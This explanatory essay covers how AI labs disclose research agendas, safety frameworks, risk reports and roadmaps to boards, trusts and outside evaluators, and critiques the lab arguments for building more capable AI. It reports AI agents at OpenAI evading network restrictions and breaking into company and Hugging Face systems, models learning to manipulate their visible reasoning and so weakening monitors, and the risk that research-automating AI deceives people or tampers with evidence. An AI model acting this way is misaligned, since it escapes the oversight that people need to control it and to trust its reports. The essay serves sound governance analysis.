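# How AI labs present research agendas and roadmaps to outside ethics and safety advisers

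## What labs show to outsiders, and who the outsiders are

AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, plan their research in private and then describe parts of it to people outside their management. These people include trustees, board committee members, advisers, independent testers and regulators. Labs also publish documents that anyone can read. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, now describe their research in several forms at once.

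Labs disclose some of this information voluntarily and some to comply with the law. Anthropic voluntarily published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. OpenAI has a comparable policy, the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of a California statute on frontier AI and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The two documents overlap, and OpenAI keeps both.

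Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a problem for labs that want outside scrutiny. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help attackers, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives different readers different versions of the information.

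### The documents

A research agenda is a company's statement of which problems it will work on and why. It can be quite general. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) give as examples DeepMind's focus on reinforcement learning (training a system through trial and reward) and Anthropic's focus on empirical safety research. They point out that the agenda influences which projects a company takes up, so an adviser who can influence it can affect those choices early. Such an adviser might press for more safety research or warn against letting capabilities advance faster than safety measures.

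A roadmap is a research agenda with goals, and usually dates, that let someone judge progress. Anthropic has one for safety. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the roadmap's goals "ambitious but achievable" and says they are not hard commitments.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* itself is another type of document, a safety framework, which is a company's standing policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. Frameworks usually rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help to someone with an undergraduate science background who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. The severe risks in OpenAI's document for regulators include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI commits in that document not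 to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless it adds protections that lower it.

Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released, plus some that it uses only in-house, as of a date no more than thirty days before publication. Anthropic must explain in the report whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks, and acknowledge any roadmap goals it has missed.

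Outsiders can hold a company to some of these documents more firmly than to others. Missing a roadmap goal is embarrassing, but violating a safety framework means breaking the company's own stated rules. A competent reader with enough evidence can show when a risk report is wrong.

Roadmaps, frameworks and risk reports mostly cover safety, though, and much less of what a company intends to build next. Anthropic's roadmap has goals for security, alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend), safeguards and policy, but none of those headings covers research to make models more capable. Outsiders learn about some of that research in other ways. For example, Anthropic commits to regularly briefing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of shareholders that helps choose the company's board, on model training.

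### The readers

"Outsider" here means someone outside management. Board committees and trusts are the first kind, fairly close to the company and with some formal power over it. For example, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees material changes to the framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators. Advisory councils have no such power. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, set one up in late 2022 to comment on a limited number of its products.

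Evaluators test models or check a company's claims about them, sometimes while working inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI. Governments see the documents their laws require, such as the framework that OpenAI files under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The public sees what remains after redaction (the removal of material before a given reader sees a document), as in Anthropic's published risk reports.

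### From draft to decision

Anthropic has published its procedure for risk reports step by step, which makes it a convenient case to follow.

Anthropic's staff experts carry out the assessment and write the draft. At this stage the company controls nearly everything, including which tests to run, how to interpret the results, and whether an unreleased model is risky enough to include in the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic "usually" also asks trusted outsiders for comments, but does not promise to.

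The report goes next to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to approve any development or deployment plans that depend on it. Only after they have approved the report do they send it to the board and the trust, with their decision and the internal feedback. The feedback is useful because it lets the trustees see what the company's own staff found unconvincing.

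The report then goes out in several versions. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and staff with ordinary clearance receive one with minimal redactions. A formal outside reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic can cut much more from the public version. It lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons, and says the list is not complete. It promises to disclose that each cut exists and to try to justify it briefly. Anthropic alone decides what to cut, but a formal reviewer also comments on whether the cuts are reasonable, which provides some check.

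Anthropic also chooses the reviewers, but since April 2026 the trust has had the power to approve the choice and to request a review (Anthropic 2026, version history). Without such a request, the policy requires a full outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research (AI that does the work of the people who build AI) and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the conclusions.

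Outside readers use the document in quite different ways, and their responses can lead to changes in it. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In announcing that review, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in ways the updated review anticipated.

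The company may also influence the outsiders' response. When METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff required review and approval of the write-up because METR had received sensitive information. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the post. Disclosure lets readers take the review into account, but they still cannot tell what an unreviewed version would have contained.

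The last step is for the company to decide whether to act. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to recommend ways to reduce risk, and says it intends their judgments to carry weight with the public and its employees. The review procedure does not oblige the company to adopt the recommendations. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which does such evaluations itself, says that if the findings of evaluators inside companies count for little in actual decisions, the exercise "may not amount to much".

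### Power, and when it arrives

Executives hold most of the power in that sequence, and Anthropic is not unusual in this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies and scored nine of them at 10 per cent or less for oversight by a board risk committee. In most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

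The powers that other bodies do have can be roughly ranked by strength. The weakest is the right to be informed, which Anthropic's board and trust ordinarily have over a risk report. The next is the right to be consulted. Anthropic's board changes the *Responsible Scaling Policy* "in consultation with" the trust, which means the board hears the trust's views but can still decide against them.

The power to approve is much stronger, because a body that holds it can stop a decision by withholding approval. The trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers. The board and the trust must both approve a risk report when a marginal-risk argument, the claim that Anthropic's own systems add relatively little to the danger from other developers' systems, plays a major role in the decision to proceed.

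Under a veto, a decision goes ahead unless the body objects, so the body has to notice in time and be willing to confront the people who made the decision. OpenAI's board has something close to a veto, since it can reverse a decision by the company's leadership or order a different course.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that at most labs an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. That seems right for advisory councils and evaluators, but it fits less well where a board or trust must give its approval. Governments are a separate case because their powers come from statute rather than the company's consent.

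They offer bank supervision as a better model. A bank supervisor starts with a question, can move on to a warning and then an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. The milder steps are usually enough because the bank knows the supervisor can take stronger ones. Their counterexample is the Swiss regulator FINMA, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them over several years, but never used the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

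Timing can matter as much as the rung. An adviser who hears of a plan beforehand can ask for a different experiment or a delay, while one who hears afterwards can resign or ask for a reversal, which is harder and sometimes impossible. In June 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its earlier ethics board, and nine of the eleven members quit. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want plans to be challenged before the decision, by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the plan going through. They argue that a challenge recorded afterwards shows that somebody heard the dissent, but not that it could have changed anything.

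Anthropic's ordinary procedure is late by that standard. The board and trust learn of a decision after the executives have made it. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and trust receiving it, and then have thirty days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and trust do theirs.

Outside testers have often received a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got past network restrictions and compromised parts of both OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

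### Designing a board, and what it can know

A company that sets up a body of advisers decides most of these things in advance, deliberately or not. Schuett and colleagues group these decisions into five design choices. They use "ethics board" for any collective body meant to promote a company's ethical behaviour, so their list applies whether or not the body has real power.

The first choice is what the board will be responsible for. It might advise the directors on research priorities, oversee the release of models and papers, help with risk assessments, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles, or serve as a contact for whistleblowers. These jobs need different people. A part-time board can comment on an agenda but would struggle to review how a whole company manages risk.

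A board's legal structure involves a trade-off between access to information and independence. An internal board, made up of employees, finds things out more easily, but management can disband it. A board that is a separate legal entity is more independent and can hold a contract that binds the company, but it takes longer to learn how the company really works.

Membership covers how people join and leave, how many members there are, what they know and how much time they give. Axon's former board held two official meetings a year. The authors would forbid removing members for the substance of their decisions, because a company could otherwise dismiss its critics.

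The rules for a board's decisions cover voting, the power to call an urgent meeting, and whether the decisions bind the company. In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board the authors knew of whose decisions were binding. It can overrule the company on what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. If a company ignores a binding decision, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. The authors still expect many companies to resist giving a board that much power.

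The fifth choice, resources, covers money, outside expertise and information. Meta pays for its board through a trust, several years ahead, which makes it harder to use the budget as leverage. Access to information is harder to secure. An external board knows only what is public and what the company chooses to share. Schuett and colleagues point out that, without lying, the company can leave things out, stress the favourable parts, send material late, or bury the important page in a long document. They advise combining and cross-checking sources, because managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative. They consider internal auditors and outside assurance firms likely to be the most objective.

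Cross-checking depends on somebody inside the company having the right answer. In the OpenAI incident, engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. An adviser who asked about the traffic in June could have received an honest answer that missed its significance. This is a reason to want advisers who can examine the evidence themselves instead of relying on what management has understood. Anthropic says one aim of its own programme is to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands.

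Access of that kind still depends on the company. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to place staff inside OpenAI for six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the assessors may request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

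## How research agendas justify building more capable AI

A lab that warns about advanced AI while building it has to explain why it is building it, and it usually does so in its research agenda. Four arguments recur: labs need the strongest models to study safety; AI systems will do much of the alignment research themselves; society adapts better if AI arrives in steps; and other developers will build the technology anyway, so one company's restraint would achieve little. An adviser who supports an agenda's plans for more capable AI relies on at least one of these arguments, whether or not anyone has spelled out its premises.

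### Safety research needs the strongest models

One argument for building more capable AI is that some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, and some safety techniques work only on them. Outsiders cannot easily get access to these models or pay for the computing power to study them. On this argument, an organisation that cares about safety should build frontier models, which are at or near the limit of what AI can currently do.

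Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that a main reason it exists is the need to do safety research on frontier models. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group there, made the argument more bluntly in *The Checklist* (2024), a personal essay on what a company like Anthropic would have to get right. He wrote that its safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology", and that a company would lose most of its chance to contribute if it ran short of computing power, botched a big training run or missed an important new method. He therefore called staying close to the frontier, within the limits of the company's safety policy, "perhaps our top priority" for the period before AI can do most human work.

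The history of the field supports the argument that capability research can advance safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives two examples. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and was key to the early AI assistants. The other is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It is one of OpenAI's main safety tools, and it became possible only once OpenAI had built models that reason in this way. But Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, also reports that OpenAI can rely on such monitoring less and less as models become more capable. Newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and they are getting better at manipulating the reasoning they do write.

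The argument's biggest weakness is that it has no stopping point. If safety work requires a place at the frontier, it also requires whatever a company must do to stay there. Pachocki recalls that around 2017 OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned to use, because it saw no other way to be at the frontier. He now gives the same reason for steering OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development, though he also says he does not think that greatly accelerating this research is the right collective choice, especially in the short term.

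Researchers don't strictly need to build a model to study it, because a lab can give outsiders access, as Anthropic does with METR and OpenAI with Transluce. OpenAI also gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute, partly to support ideas that people can pursue outside the big labs. But OpenAI argues that labs are in a "unique position" to do alignment work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. That is true at present, though partly because the labs decide who gets access to their models.

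Anthropic has had to answer the related worry that a safety-minded lab speeds up everyone else. In *Core Views*, it said that it generally did not publish its capability research, and that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research before releasing it. Later, in *The Checklist*, Bowman wanted Anthropic to be able to release, fairly quickly, even AI that could replace most remote workers, partly so that others would benefit and partly "to keep ourselves viable as a business". A company that relies on sales to pay for its research will find it much harder to hold back models regularly than to hold back one.

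### AI systems will do the alignment research

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) contains an early and unusually complete version of this argument. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Nobody knows a solution to alignment that will keep working however capable AI becomes.
2. An AI system with human-level ability in the relevant fields could make faster progress on the problem than people can.
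3. People can make that first system safe enough with techniques they have or can soon develop.
4. People can check its work, because "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it".

A lab should therefore build such a system and use it to align its more capable successors.

A year later, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new OpenAI team based on this argument, whose goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, within four years. It would first train models, using other AI systems to help people evaluate work they couldn't judge alone. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the models. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods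 detected them.

Bowman's essay has a chapter called "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". He expected that if adequate safeguards existed for broadly superhuman AI, it would probably be because AI had sped up safety research beforehand.

In 2022, OpenAI itself raised the most serious objection to using AI for alignment research, which is that the least capable model that could help might already be too dangerous to use unless it was properly aligned. A lab would then have to solve alignment before it could use the model meant to help solve it. OpenAI answered that a research assistant could be fairly narrow, with human-level ability only in the relevant fields. It added that language models do not pursue goals of their own "out of the box", and that the assistant would not need unrestricted internet access.

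That answer is less convincing now that the systems doing research at OpenAI are agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Pachocki says the agents that broke into Hugging Face kept to one boundary, against manipulating people, but ignored others that were clearly in the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them.

Checking the work may also be harder than OpenAI assumed. Anthropic warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that once AI can automate AI research, it may be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and may be good at deceiving people and tampering with evidence. Anthropic recommends very high standards of proof at that point, including careful study of whether key evidence is suspect. A reviewer can usually spot a mistake in a proof more easily than write the proof, but it is much less clear that a reviewer can spot an experiment that the experimenter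 has rigged.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". But an automated safety researcher can also work on capabilities, and the argument gives no reason to expect safety work to advance faster than capabilities work. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot assume safety will keep pace and that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It says it will slow or stop development if it cannot provide sufficient safeguards. Its case for going ahead rests on people remaining in charge while they find out how to do so safely.

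### OpenAI's two dates

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described progress towards an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 in a livestream, as Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. The company now gives March 2028 as the date for the automated researcher.

OpenAI met the first goal. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.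 The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a great deal too.

These figures are better evidence of heavy use than of independence. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Fortune (2026) cited the same two findings when describing how far people were still in charge. Harvey describes the 2028 goal as a system that can handle entire research projects autonomously, which would be a much bigger step.

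The announcement also gives less information about alignment than the original argument would require. OpenAI sorted the agents' work by phase, such as designing an experiment, writing code or analysing results, so readers cannot tell how much of it was meant to make models safer and how much to make them more capable. Pachocki mentions both purposes together. He writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but does not prioritise this because of the urgency it feels about recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research. An adviser who supports recursive self-improvement for the sake of alignment research would want to know how much of the work went to each.

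### What happened to the 20 per cent

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to spend "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. This was probably the most concrete promise any lab had made about the safety half of its agenda, so it is a good test of whether that half gets the resources it is promised.

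For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team. They said the team never received anything close to the promised amount. It had a much smaller allocation in the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed each quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budget meetings, senior managers routinely refused. The team did publish research, including experiments in using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

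OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it and just after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources were anonymous and some had reasons to be unhappy with the company, but Leike's account fits theirs. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by thanking him and describing an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work for future ones.

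The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board briefly fired Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted for the firing and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over resources. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Either way, whether the promise was kept depended heavily on who took part when managers allocated the chips.

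The wording of the compute pledge would have made it hard to enforce in any case. According to one source, nobody told the team whether it was due 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until a large final instalment. OpenAI's announcement also dedicated the compute to superintelligence alignment. The company called the team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work towards the total.

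The words "secured to date" limited the promise in a less obvious way, by fixing the amount of computing capacity while the company kept growing. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in July 2023 and doubled it every year. After three years it would have 800 units. On the most generous reading, the promise would still be worth 20 units, or 2.5 per cent of the total. On the reading of 5 per cent a year, the share would be about 0.6 per cent. Outsiders who remembered the headline figure of 20 per cent would have greatly overestimated the share.

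In 2026, after the agents' break-in, OpenAI expanded its automatic monitoring of agents and again gave a figure of 20 per cent, this time as the rough share of the monitored systems' computing power that the monitoring would need. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not disclose how much of its total computing power this covers, so outsiders again do not know the amount behind the percentage. The new arrangement has one clear advantage over the old, which is that the monitoring runs alongside the models. Its budget should therefore grow as OpenAI uses them more, and no research team has to ask for it each quarter.

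### Gradual release lets society learn

People are bad at predicting how a new kind of AI will fail or how others will use it. If developers build and release systems in small steps, problems should show up while they are still small, and lessons from one system should help with the next. On this view, a series of modest releases is safer than one very large advance after a long period without releases. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes this approach: "we move forward taking incremental steps, while measuring and testing continuously".

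In 2022, some customers using OpenAI's InstructGPT models for their own work found that these models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, were much less creative than the models they were based on. OpenAI had not noticed the problem from public benchmarks.

The case for building more capable AI in steps depends on each step being small. Google DeepMind states this assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its safety agenda for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that roughly matches human abilities. The agenda assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as inputs such as computing power and research effort rise smoothly. Developers could then find problems by testing each system before building the next. But capabilities could still grow very quickly over months or years, because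 the assumption ties them to inputs, and inputs can rise very quickly if AI speeds up AI research.

Google DeepMind's agenda covers misuse by people, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks that arise when many parties have conflicting incentives. Nolan (2025) explained in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* that the agenda concentrates on what DeepMind and other labs should do to prevent severe harm, and that it describes the arrival of powerful AI by 2030 as plausible. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, told Nolan that the effort was admirable but that much more was needed. He thought developers were far closer to building superhuman systems than to understanding how to control them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that AGI was too loosely defined for anyone to evaluate the claims scientifically.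 A Google spokesperson replied that the measures would apply under more than one definition.

Google's answer deals with Khlaaf's objection better than with Aguirre's. A test for dangerous abilities is useful whatever the system is called. But if control is years behind capability, gradual progress still leads the developer to a system it can't control.

OpenAI has been cautious about how far lessons from one generation of models apply to the next. In 2022 it wrote that after a major discontinuity, most lessons from systems like InstructGPT could be of little direct use. More recently it has described lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive. Pachocki now expects jumps in the next few years at least as large as those since 2023, and worries that nobody is prepared. That expectation is hard to reconcile with a process in which society absorbs each step before the next.

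Gradual development also differs from gradual release, because companies use their newest systems in-house first. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests did so before the public had any chance to learn from them. OpenAI has responded by disclosing more about what happens inside the company, including its figures on automated research, and it wants the law to require all leading developers to track their progress publicly. It also says it has moved safety work earlier in a model's development. These responses seem sensible, but they rely on disclosure and internal testing to do what gradual release was supposed to do.

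### Others will build it anyway

One argument for building more capable AI starts from the premise that the danger depends on everyone who builds it. If a careful company stops while others continue, the technology arrives anyway, and the company loses its chance to influence how. On this view, a company should judge itself by its marginal risk, the risk its own systems add, and continue if that risk is small and the benefits are large enough.

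The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, argues that pausing development while rivals continue could backfire. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic explains that the earlier policy aimed to keep the risks of its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now thinks that if one developer paused and the rest did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

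The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It must make additional disclosures when it judges that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must then compare its models and protections with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the trust can use these disclosures to judge the argument when it needs their approval.

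The argument is troubling because every developer can use it at once. In an invented case with five labs, the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if only one lab runs a certain kind of system, and each further lab adds 1 percentage point. With all five running it, the chance is 14 per cent, and any one lab could lower it only to 13 per cent by stopping. Each can therefore truthfully report that its marginal risk is 1 point. The five reports add up to 5 points, so the other 9 appear in no lab's calculation, although the labs could remove them if all five stopped.

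Anthropic defines a marginal-risk argument as one that takes into account "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but rivals' risks are not entirely unavoidable. A strong new model can lead competitors to spend more, release sooner or copy a technique. If Anthropic's progress makes others move faster, Anthropic is partly responsible for some of the risk it attributes to them.

Anthropic answers that this is a collective action problem, and that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. It also promises to admit when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution to risk is limited. This prevents the company from calling a dangerous model safe merely because others are dangerous too. Anthropic says it would strongly consider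 pausing to make its models safer even where no written commitment requires a pause.

Anthropic has also made some promises that depend on what competitors do. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every rival at that level can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary. These commitments follow from the marginal-risk argument, since a lab gives up less by waiting when nobody is close behind. Their weakness is that they require evidence about rivals, while labs keep their best models and their security secret from each other. Anthropic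 concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether the conditions apply.

OpenAI's Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that the world will need them to defend against other AI by securing important computer systems, stopping rogue agents as they act, and inventing new protections. He is claiming that a company's models reduce danger, which is a stronger claim than saying they add little.

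An AI system that is good at finding weaknesses can attack as well as defend. In August 2026 OpenAI had to put tighter restrictions on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Pachocki says that the defensive case for building more capable AI must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants voluntary slowdowns, followed by safety requirements that apply to everyone.

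### Telling safety progress from general progress

All these arguments are easier to accept if safety is advancing with capability, and labs regularly offer evidence that it is. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model a hundred times larger. In 2026 Pachocki wrote that Astra was significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But a more capable model often does better on a safety test simply because it does better on most tests. Anyone judging such evidence needs to know how much of the improvement would have happened without any safety research.

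*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, 2024) gives each language model a single score for general capability. The researchers collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. To calculate the general score, the researchers used a statistical method called principal component analysis, which finds the single combination of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models.

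For each safety benchmark, they then calculated how closely the models' safety scores followed their capability scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on the two measures. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are exactly reversed, and around 0 if knowing one order doesn't help you guess the other.

Here is the calculation with five invented models and two invented safety tests, where a higher score is better:

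| Model | General capability | Truthfulness test | Resistance to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 31 | 55 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 38 | 40 |
| D | 65 | 60 | 65 |
| E | 80 | 72 | 50 |

The calculation ranks the models from lowest to highest in each column. Models A to E rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5 on truthfulness. The squared differences between each model's two ranks add up to 2. For five models without ties, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24), or 0.9. On resistance to misuse, the ranks are 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. Their squared differences from the capability ranks add up to 26, so the correlation is −0.3.

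In this example, a company could raise its truthfulness score just by training a bigger model. Presenting that rise as a result of its safety research would be what the researchers call safetywashing. The misuse test is more useful for judging safety work because greater capability does not improve a model's score on it.

Many real benchmarks resembled the invented truthfulness test. Ren and colleagues found that scores correlated strongly with models' general capability on widely used tests of truthfulness and knowledge about ethics, and on some tests used to study how people might supervise stronger AI. Correlations were much lower for tests of social bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were generally less safe.

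Whether a property closely followed general capability could depend on how it was measured. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, closely followed general capability because it also rewards getting the answer right, but a measure of calibration error alone did not.

A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. People are better off with a model that makes fewer false statements, whatever the reason. The correlation also depends on which models the researchers include and how developers trained them, so it can change. It is useful because it shows where extra safety effort is needed, given that competition will push capability up anyway. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. An adviser could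 ask a lab to do the same for each safety result in its agenda, and to show how much better the new model does than its general ability alone would predict.

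## What a published safety roadmap contains

Anthropic (2026) lists its plans for making its models safer on a public web page called the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The page first appeared in February 2026 with the third version of the company's safety policy, which requires Anthropic to keep a roadmap and report on its progress. By 19 October the company had set twelve goals, counting two projects that shared an entry as separate goals. It says it has at least broadly achieved six. It retired one, and five were still open in late November.

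Anthropic also keeps a log of changes and an archive of goals it has closed or substantially changed. The archive, *Previous goals* (2026), preserves the original wording, so readers can compare what the company set out to do with what it later accepted as success.

### The parts of a goal

Each goal belongs to an area. Security covers theft, sabotage and manipulation of the models, safeguards cover dangerous use by people, alignment covers harm that models might cause on their own, and policy covers what governments should do. One goal is "cross-cutting". Anthropic describes each goal and gives a target date. For some goals, it also says how confident it is of success and what will count as completing the goal.

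One of the first goals to close concerned how long Anthropic keeps customers' data. Many customers have a "zero data retention" policy, which protects sensitive information, but misuse would be much harder to detect if every customer had one. The company aimed to finish a "comprehensive internal report" on the subject by 1 April 2026 and was "highly confident" of doing so. Within six weeks of the report, it would either publish a new goal or announce that it would not publish one.

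Staff finished the report on 29 March. On 5 May Anthropic announced that it would not set a new goal, saying that other internal processes would put enough pressure on the work. That fully met the test. But Anthropic had said in its short description of the original goal that it would "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it", so anyone who read only the description would have expected more than the test required.

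Other goals have looser tests. Anthropic's main security goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. Its first policy goal was to develop and share "ambitious policy proposals", but it did not state how confident it was of meeting that goal or how it would measure ambition.

### Two purposes and two versions

One of Anthropic's two stated reasons for publishing the roadmap is to create a "forcing function" inside the company, something that makes people do work they would otherwise put off. Many of the goals need departments with different managers and priorities to cooperate, and a public target gives them all a reason to do so.

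Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, but gives his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He describes an example from before the roadmap existed, the effort to make models resist jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Staff had to build filters into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. They also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and get partner companies to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something like its safety policy, but he is much less sure that the result justified the effort.

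The other reason is to set an example. Anthropic hopes other developers will publish their own goals, and that policymakers and customers will see where safety practices are heading.

Anthropic gives the unredacted roadmap to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The public version omits sensitive intellectual property and details that might help attackers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to disclosing each cut it makes to a public risk report, but includes no such commitment for the roadmap. The roadmap's web page has only a general note that redactions exist.

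Sharing the full text so widely provides some protection against false claims of success, since any employee can compare a public update with the original goal. Anthropic's staff also have a channel for reporting breaches of the policy, but a missed goal isn't a breach because the goals are "not hard commitments".

### Every goal since February

The table shows all twelve goals and what had happened to them by late November 2026.

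| Goal | Date set | First target | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch security "moonshot" projects | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Apr 2026 | None | Complete by 2 April |
| Report on data retention | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Apr 2026 | None | Complete on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Proposals for policymakers | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Jul 2026 | None | Complete, according to an update of 8 July |
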